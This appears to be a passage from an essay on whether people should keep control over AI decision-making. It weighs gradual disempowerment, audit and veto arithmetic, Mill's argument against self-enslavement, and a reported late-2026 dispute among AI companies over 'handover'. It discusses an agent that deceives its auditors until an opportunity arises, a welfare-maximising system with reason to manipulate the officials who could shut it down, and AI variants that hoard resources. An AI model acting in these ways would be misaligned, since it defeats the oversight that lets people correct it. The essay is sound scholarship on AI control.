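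### What else changes with capability

The officers will probably catch a smaller share of the agent's errors as it improves. A better agent presumably makes fewer obvious mistakes, such as misreading a date, and the mistakes that remain are harder to see. Physicians in one experiment already tended to accept wrong answers that cited a plausible source. If the officers caught only 20% of the agent's errors and still wrongly reversed 2% of its correct decisions, the veto would reduce total errors only if the agent's error rate was above about 9%.

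Rarer mistakes also give officers less practice at catching them. Someone who reviews 20 files a day would see an error about once a week if the agent were wrong 1% of the time, and she might not find out whether she had caught it. Eventually the agent may rely on medical evidence or statistical patterns that she can't evaluate. She could still approve its decisions, but her approval would not be evidence that they were correct.

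Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will put companies that maintain strict human oversight at a disadvantage to those that let AI systems make faster and better decisions about investments and suppliers, perhaps enough to put them out of business. States face similar pressure from rivals, especially in war. A public benefits office has no such competitors, but its minister can compare its costs and delays with those of a neighbouring country.

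Pairing people with AI doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If the people on these teams have let their assistants shape their judgments and actions, the teams could outperform people working alone while doing work that fits human values less well.

### Gradual disempowerment

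When the benefits office gives its agent more authority, it gets more accurate decisions in return. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many exchanges like this, each of them sensible by itself, could leave people unable to get what they want from society at all. No AI system would have to seize power or disobey anyone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people a good deal of what they want.
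2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thinking.
3. If AI replaces that work and thinking, both influences will weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage will spread, because economic power can buy political influence and political power can change the economy.
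6. In the end people may be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and unable to reverse this.

The step about dependence is the most original. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money to spend. Governments depend on people too. Some states funded by oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. Rulers also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders that an AI security force might carry out.

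Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having governments tax AI profits and share out the money, moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments have less power over the state than people whose taxes support it, so they would need to be confident that it will keep serving them.

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean satisfying what people want, so they don't assume that human control is valuable for its own sake. If they are right, keeping humans in control and satisfying their preferences can conflict within each office but go together across society. Each minister who hands decisions to an accurate agent may please the public, but together these handovers remove some of the reasons governments have to please it.

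People can rely on AI without being disempowered in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts only a permanent loss of people's practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements for AI. It notes that people could suffer this loss while remaining numerous and prosperous. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A country that let AI agents decide every appeal but could still replace them would have lost much less than one that could no longer replace them.

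### Objections to the gradual story

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay on the Alignment Forum, questions how everyone could lose power if AI systems did what their owners wanted. It argues that even if nobody earned wages, the machines' owners would still receive income, and governments could tax any earnings that AI systems kept. People with money would still decide which films and ideas to fund. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful, superhumanly capable advisers to warn them before they lost control. The essay's rough guess is that everybody losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

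This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* people would lose power, but most people still could. If a few dozen people owned or commanded the AI systems that ran the world, we could identify who had decision authority, but nobody would have enough power to hold them to account. Under the accountability-preserving conception, both are necessary. Most people's preferences might also count for very little, in which case that world would fall far short under both conceptions of alignment.

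Good advisers also might not be enough. Suppose several countries are in an arms race and each has an AI diplomat that faithfully represents it. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's writers doubts that the diplomats would necessarily stop the race. They might instead compete to make threats they can't withdraw, or a weaker country might reject a complicated deal because it fears being exploited by a cleverer rival. Nobody knows whether problems like this get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together, but the expectation that AI advice will prevent gradual disempowerment seems to depend on their getting easier.

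A commenter in an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different doubt, with a half-serious "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't make them wiser. If someone would rather not question her beliefs or hear about distant risks, a system that respects this may leave her exposed to disaster. Developers could build systems that favour the preferences people would endorse on reflection, but they would then be choosing which preferences count, and it would be less clear that users were in control. This is compatible with the preference-satisfying conception, some versions of which already aim at what people would want if they knew more, but it is a problem for anyone who wants people to keep authority.

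In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the story of a gradual loss of influence leaves out politics. It describes how one loss leads to another, but not how people notice, organise and fight back. Technologies have rarely spread through societies without conflict, and fear of what AI might do could itself cause upheaval before the systems are powerful enough to do it. Jedlička therefore expects many possible paths, some of which reverse.

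A gradual loss of human control is most worrying where AI systems work well, because most people have little reason to protest against an office that makes fewer mistakes every year, even if they would have trouble changing it later. People do resist losses they can see. If an AI agent wrongly refused benefits to thousands of families, they would probably protest, as people did over the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

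### Why people may still need control

The calculation about the officers' veto assumed that everyone knew how often the agent was wrong. Suppose there is some chance that an update has left the agent wrong on 60% of appeals without anyone noticing. If it has, the same officers would cut its mistakes from 600 in every 1,000 to 308. Their veto adds about 15 mistakes per 1,000 appeals when the agent is sound and removes 292 when it is faulty, so on average it reduces mistakes if the chance of such a fault is above about 5%.

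People may be able to get this protection without reversing the agent's correct decisions one by one. Independent judges could re-examine 50 random decisions each month without changing them, and the head of appeals could halt the agent if the judges found three or more mistakes. If the agent's error rate had risen to 10%, this rule would halt it in about 89% of months. It would needlessly halt an agent with a 1% error rate in only about 1.4% of months. People would keep control over whether to use the agent.

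Random checks afterwards also prevent the agent from knowing which cases the judges will pick. But they work only as long as the judges can tell right decisions from wrong ones. A deceptive agent might make wrong decisions that look right, or behave well for years until it saw an opportunity worth the risk. If so, the people who rely on its clean record will be the least prepared when its behaviour changes.

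*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends human control without relying on moral or political values. Even someone who should usually trust a system's judgment over her own may find evidence that it is mistaken or working outside the area where it is reliable. The office therefore needs someone who regularly reconsiders whether to trust the system and can act on what she finds.

Anthropic gives a related reason for asking its Claude models not to undermine human oversight "during the current phase of development", as the constitution by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues puts it. Safety takes priority mainly because Anthropic worries that its attempts to give Claude good enough values will fail, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Oversight is meant as insurance against that failure. This argument is convincing while people can't check a system's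 values, but it weakens as they get better at checking them.

#### If AI stops needing people

Some people hope that AI systems will treat us well because they need us. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines this hope with a model in which people and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI lets people get four times as much from the same resources, so that they need only a quarter of the stock to live as well as they did before AI. If an AI that didn't care about people could achieve 60% as much without their help as with it, it would do better to give them that quarter and keep the other 75%. If it could achieve 80% as much without them, it would do better to keep everything.

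In this model, people who are no longer needed stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them or if they can still harm its interests enough. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that this leverage will shrink as AI becomes more capable. New kinds of work that only people can do might prevent this.

Caring may not last, either. Mohseni shows that if AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than others, the population stays aligned only while misaligned variants are reliably penalised. Developers might retire them, monitors might catch them, or customers might stop using them. This is one of the better arguments that the two goals converge, because it gives people who care only about satisfying preferences a lasting reason to preserve the power to punish and replace AI systems. It doesn't establish that a person must do the monitoring, though, since aligned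 AI monitors could presumably do some of it if someone could keep them aligned.

#### AI on the applicant's side

More capable AI could also make human control more effective. An applicant's own AI adviser could read her file, find the page that the office's agent misunderstood and explain the problem to an officer in two sentences. A similar assistant might tell the officer which objections to take seriously.

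Suppose this help lets officers catch 80% of the agent's errors and wrongly reverse only 0.2% of its correct decisions. Even if the agent is wrong just 1% of the time, their veto now reduces mistakes from 10 in 1,000 to about 4. The veto would cause more mistakes than it prevents only if the agent were wrong less than about 0.25% of the time.

These numbers are also hypothetical, and a second AI system might share the first one's blind spots. The officer could also start following her assistant as passively as she once followed the agent. Her decisions might still improve, but the improvement would come from the second system. She keeps real authority only if she understands the objections well enough to reject bad ones.

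### If people could verify alignment

If engineers could prove that an AI system does what it is supposed to do and will keep doing it, people would lose one of their best reasons for controlling it, which is to guard against hidden faults. Other reasons would remain, because proving that a system is aligned doesn't settle whom it is aligned with. If a minister wants to save money by refusing valid claims, an agent that reliably serves her is more dangerous to applicants than an unreliable one, and they would still need a tribunal and an election to control the minister.

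Verifying that the agent cared about everyone's welfare would be more reassuring, but it wouldn't necessarily protect anyone's authority. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a system with this goal has a strong reason not to harm humanity but a much weaker reason not to manipulate the few people who can switch it off. Suppose it serves 10 million people and 20 officials can stop it. If manipulating the officials lowers each one's welfare by 100 units, the total loss is 2,000 units. If the manipulation also prevents mistaken shutdowns, and so raises everyone's welfare by only 0.001 units, the total gain is 10,000 units.

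Clark identifies several ways to avoid this result. The system might treat people's autonomy as a limit that no gain in welfare can outweigh. Or it might count unaccountable power as a loss to everyone who lives under it, so that manipulating 20 officials harms all 10 million people. It would also have a reason to leave the officials alone if it expected them to catch some of its mistakes. Clark's argument applies only to systems that expect no such benefit from correction, and it is unclear how many AI systems will be like that. But it shows that if people also want to keep the power to say no, "aligned with human welfare" is too vague a standard to verify.

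People would also still have to decide questions they haven't made up their minds about, such as how much to spend on disabled people, because no system can discover a decision that nobody has made. The arguments that public power needs authorisation, or that nobody should live at another's mercy, don't assume that the agent makes mistakes, so proving that it makes none would not refute them.

Verification would make some of this control easier. If an agent reliably applies whatever rules parliament passes, people can change the rules without losing accuracy, whereas a large staff of officers might take years to learn the new ones. Verification wouldn't help people who wanted an officer to approve every appeal. If she reversed the agent's decision, she would be making a mistake by the standard she was applying, unless the applicant had told her something the agent didn't know.

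## Whether people may permanently hand over decisions to AI

Suppose citizens vote to let an AI system write the rules for disability allowances, with no way to reverse the decision later. If the authority to write the rules belongs to them, it seems they can give it away, but doing so would end the authority that made their vote count.

### Tasks, fields and handovers

The head of appeals delegates a task when she asks an AI system to summarise one medical file and then decides the case herself. The office delegates a field of decisions when it lets the benefits agent decide every appeal, but parliament can still change the rules or give the work back to officers. In a handover, people give AI systems the authority to make decisions and either can't take it back or don't intend to.

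A country can permanently hand over a decision to AI without anyone choosing to do so. If it has dismissed the officers who used to make the decision and lost their records, it may be unable to take the decision back, even if the minister always called the arrangement a trial. A country that intends the handover to be permanent can still change its mind if it has kept the means to make the decision itself.

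Handovers also differ in breadth. A narrow one would let AI route aircraft permanently, while the broadest would let it permanently decide the direction of society. AI companies and their critics argued about the broadest kind in late 2026.

### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill asks whether the law should enforce a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave. Mill usually wants society to leave people alone when their choices mainly affect themselves, but he makes an exception here. His argument goes roughly like this:

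1. We leave a person's voluntary choices alone out of respect for his liberty.
2. By selling himself, he gives up all use of his liberty after that single act.
3. So respect for his liberty gives us no reason to enforce the sale.

Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". His argument against selling oneself into slavery doesn't depend on how the master behaves, so it would apply even to an AI system that treated people well. People who voted for a permanent handover would be using their authority to give that authority up. If they later wanted it back, their earlier choice would be a poor reason to refuse them.

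Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. Ordinary choices also permanently close off options, as when someone has a child or spends her savings. Mill can reply that she still decides nearly everything else. But then his argument gets weaker as a handover gets narrower. A country that permanently let AI route its aircraft, for example, would still govern itself.

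A permanent handover of decisions to AI is harder to justify than a slavery contract in one respect, because someone who sells himself into slavery gives up only his own freedom, while a majority that votes for a handover also gives away the authority of those who voted against it, of children and of people not yet born. Even a unanimous vote couldn't waive the duty officials will have to answer future applicants.

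In another respect, permanently handing over decisions to AI is easier to justify than slavery, because a master uses a slave for the master's benefit and a well-designed AI system would act for the people who appointed it. The system would be more like a guardian whom a woman with early dementia chooses to manage her affairs. But she needs a guardian because she is losing the ability to decide, and a court can still remove a guardian who treats her badly.

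### Constitutions, central banks and Alaska

Every generation binds later ones to some extent. Thomas Jefferson objected to this and suggested in 1789 that constitutions and laws should lapse after 19 years. Countries have mostly ignored his advice, but they usually let later voters amend their constitutions. Germany's constitution is unusually restrictive because it forbids any amendment that abolishes democracy or the protection of human dignity. This rule stops one generation of voters from giving away the next generation's power, so it is more like Mill's ban on slavery contracts than like a handover.

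Central banks are a better precedent for handing over decisions. A government that sets interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election, and if people expect that, they raise prices and wages in advance. The public may therefore be better off if politicians can't easily break a promise to keep inflation low. The Bank of England has set interest rates since 1997, but the government sets its inflation target, the Treasury can give it directions in extreme economic circumstances, and parliament can repeal the arrangement. The European Central Bank's independence is harder to undo, because every member state would have to agree to change the treaties. In both cases, governments made their promise credible by making it hard but not impossible to reverse.

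Some commitments can't be undone. Russia's sale of Alaska to the United States in 1867 bound later Russians too, and countries that produce radioactive waste leave it to people who will live thousands of years from now. If irreversibility were a decisive objection by itself, nobody could justifiably do such things. But the sale of Alaska left later Russian governments free to make decisions about the rest of the country. A general handover to AI would leave people unable to decide anything important, including whether the handover had been a mistake.

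### The case for handing over

Advocates of handing over authority to AI often start with self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, summarises their argument that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical if it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone.

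Suppose a country could prevent 1,000 more deaths a year by having an AI system dispatch ambulances instead of people. If it refused, it would be hard to tell the families that their relatives died so that a person could make the decision. This is a strong argument for using the system, but the country could do so and still keep the ability to return dispatching to people.

The argument for a handover therefore depends on how much keeping that ability reduces the system's benefit. Suppose that training spare dispatchers, holding drills and occasionally shutting the system down by mistake reduce the number of lives saved from 1,000 a year to 950. A permanent handover would then save 50 more lives a year. But if the system might fail in a way that would kill 20,000 people unless somebody could take over, keeping that ability would save more lives on average as long as the annual chance of such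 a failure was above 50/20,000, or 0.25%.

Advocates argue more persuasively that people should not keep this ability because whoever holds it may abuse it. A president could switch off an impartial system for distributing food and install one that favours his supporters. Two hostile countries might trust an AI arbitrator only if neither could dismiss it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. If they were right, overruling it would usually make things worse.

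### Legitimacy, mistakes and changing values

One reply is that saving lives doesn't give a ruler the right to rule. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the issue to old arguments about autocracy. Even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, he says, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or what role the consent of most of humanity would have.

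A worldwide referendum could supply that consent once. But if the public must be able to withdraw its authorisation, as Lazar's view suggests, a permanent handover lacks legitimacy from the start, and the problem gets worse as the people who voted for it die. Someone could still accept a less legitimate arrangement to save thousands of lives, but this looks much less attractive if a reversible handover would save 95% of those lives.

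Permanence is also a reason to wait, because a country that waits can still hand over later, but it could not undo a permanent handover. In the ambulance example, 500 more people would die during a ten-year wait, but the country might learn in that time that the system has a serious fault. This argument justifies waiting only while people are still learning about the system. After that, waiting would still lead to 50 more deaths a year, and the case for it would depend on the risk that remained.

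Another problem with Alexander's condition is that people may wrongly conclude that an AI system is aligned. Teslo asks how we could ever tell. If the system is benevolent, it will presumably return authority to people who have good reason to want it back, so they gain little by making the handover permanent. If it isn't, permanence stops them from correcting their mistake. Permanence helps mainly when people want authority back for bad reasons, like the president with the food supply, and a country could guard against many such cases by requiring a long delay and a large majority to take it back.

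An AI system that matches people's values today may not match better values they develop later. If European governments in 1750 had given permanent authority to a system that served their considered values, it might have protected the slave trade. Yudkowsky's proposal tries to avoid this by following what people would want after more learning and reflection. But people would then have to trust a prediction about their own moral development, and after a permanent handover they couldn't reject it if it was wrong.

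### The dispute of November 2026

Much of the public argument concerned whether a handover will happen, which is different from whether it should. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, popularised the phrase "silent consensus" for the belief that it will. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, Ball notes that the views are his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said at the lecture that people in the industry share an intuition that machines will take over as society's driving force, but did not say they think this is good. He said he despised the idea. He argued that believers would have expected far more unemployment by now, but admitted that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to beat human competitors.

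Teslo's essay, published on 11 November, describes both resignation to AI rule and approval of it. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his "preferred outcome" but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Alexander, by contrast, says he would choose such rule under certain conditions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is weak evidence because it was her impression, not a survey result, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before.

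Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, opposes a handover but doubts that people could prevent one if companies continue as they are. He wrote in a post of 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, but he called it lazy to treat such systems as inevitable.

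#### Anthropic's employees and its chief executive

Three days later, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The report doesn't show how many employees expect this or how many endorse it, and neither view is company policy. A spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

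Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei had told the New York Times that people will want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. But he had also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if they make those decisions less well.

Amodei answered the same day in a post under his own name, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has a "mixed" view of letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei thinks more autonomy for AI is clearly desirable in many of these cases and will save many lives. The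 Straits Times notes in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios said it stood by its report.

The report and the denial can both be true, since employees may disagree with their chief executive. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds that the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz (2026) also reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the "silent consensus".

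Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks is useful, but it doesn't settle the harder cases. The benefits agent seems to be performing a task when it decides one appeal, but its reading of "substantial" across all appeals amounts to a policy. In a 2024 essay, Amodei mentions, only as one possibility, a future economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in humans and distribute resources accordingly. That would be much closer to governing than driving a car is. Somebody has to decide whether such a system is governing or performing a task, and it shouldn't be the system or the company selling it.

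Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about "human control and agency" without building anything different. Lovely (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that nobody voted for AI companies' attempt to build machines that replace people. This complaint also applies to Anthropic's competitors.

#### Altman, Brockman and the missing plan

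OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they want every leading company to make the same commitment. They propose limiting how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

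*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen if one didn't. On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei also said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

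Mowshowitz opposes handover but doubts that the other opponents have a plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative they suggest is either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed is to not build superintelligent AI. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal that people use aligned AI systems to monitor other systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks we will lose control on our present path. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

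This is a serious objection to anyone who promises both superintelligence and lasting human control. Altman and Brockman partly answer it by saying they would rather not build superintelligence than lose that control, but they need a way to tell when control would be lost and a way to stop competitors who go ahead. But the objection doesn't show that a handover would be legitimate. If people accept one only because companies have left them no alternative, their consent counts for much less, just as a man's consent to slavery would if he had no other way to get food.

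### What the companies have written down

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it shouldn't resist correction by lying or sabotage. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people gain reasons to trust them. It considers granting them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid taking that step now. Anthropic presents the priority on oversight as temporary, but it doesn't promise a handover afterwards and leaves later arrangements for people to decide.

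OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets no such period. Its versions from late 2025 say that humanity should control how people use AI and shape its behaviour. They also forbid models to pursue self-preservation, avoid shutdown or accumulate resources as ends in themselves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* also lists human control among its safety principles. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI assumes that AI will remain a "mere tool" indefinitely, and he doesn't see how it could.

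The companies also give different reasons for oversight. Anthropic mainly wants it in case Claude has been given bad values. Altman and Brockman, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. That would be a reason for limits even after people had verified the AI's values.

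OpenAI's wording is more lasting, but the company can change it, just as Anthropic can rewrite its constitution. *Our principles* says that OpenAI will update its positions as it learns more, can imagine trading off some empowerment in future, and will be open about when and why its principles change. These documents may stop a model from resisting when people take back a decision, but they can't ensure that anyone other than the model is able to make it.

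### Keeping a delegation revocable

A minister may have the right to switch off the benefits agent but be unable to do so without leaving thousands of people unpaid. To take the decisions back in practice, people need skill, information, legal power and a working alternative.

| What people need | How the office could lose it | How the office could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The experienced officers retire, and their successors have never decided an appeal | Officers regularly decide a sample of appeals without seeing the agent's answer |
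| Information | Only the supplier's system contains the agent's past readings of "substantial" | The office keeps its own record of them in plain language |
| Legal power | The contract imposes a ruinous penalty for ending it early | The agent's authority lapses after five years unless parliament renews it |
| A working alternative | The office has one supplier and has scrapped the officers' old software | A second system or a team of officers can take over, and they practise doing so |

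Officers can keep up their skill without harming applicants. Suppose the office has 10,000 appeals a year, and officers are wrong 4% of the time while the agent is wrong 1% of the time. If officers alone decided 500 of the appeals, they would make about 15 more mistakes a year than the agent would. If they instead practised on 500 cases that the agent had already decided, there would be no extra mistakes. At an hour per file, the practice would take about a third of one officer's working year. Officers might take practice less seriously than real cases, so the office should compare their answers with those of the independent judges.

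A time limit on the agent's authority has a precedent in Wilhelm von Humboldt's view, discussed in Mill's *On Liberty*, that agreements involving personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited period. Mill thought this view too simple because other people may have built their plans around a promise, but a time limit suits a public office quite well. The limit would mean little if parliament had to renew the agent's authority every time because nobody else could do the work.

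It also matters who can stop the agent. If only the supplier can, the office has given its authority to a company. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues for a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. The office could apply this by letting either parliament or the tribunal halt the agent, but requiring both to agree before anyone replaces it with a system that follows different rules. This would make it harder for a minister to halt the agent and install a more obedient one.

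People can test whether a delegation is revocable by revoking it briefly. Once a year, the office could switch the agent off for a week, let the officers decide the appeals, and count the delays and mistakes. If the officers can't get through a week of appeals, the minister should learn this from a drill, when she can switch the agent back on and train more people. A society that relied on superintelligent AI for most of its decisions couldn't switch everything off at once, but it could test one field at a time while people still understood the work.
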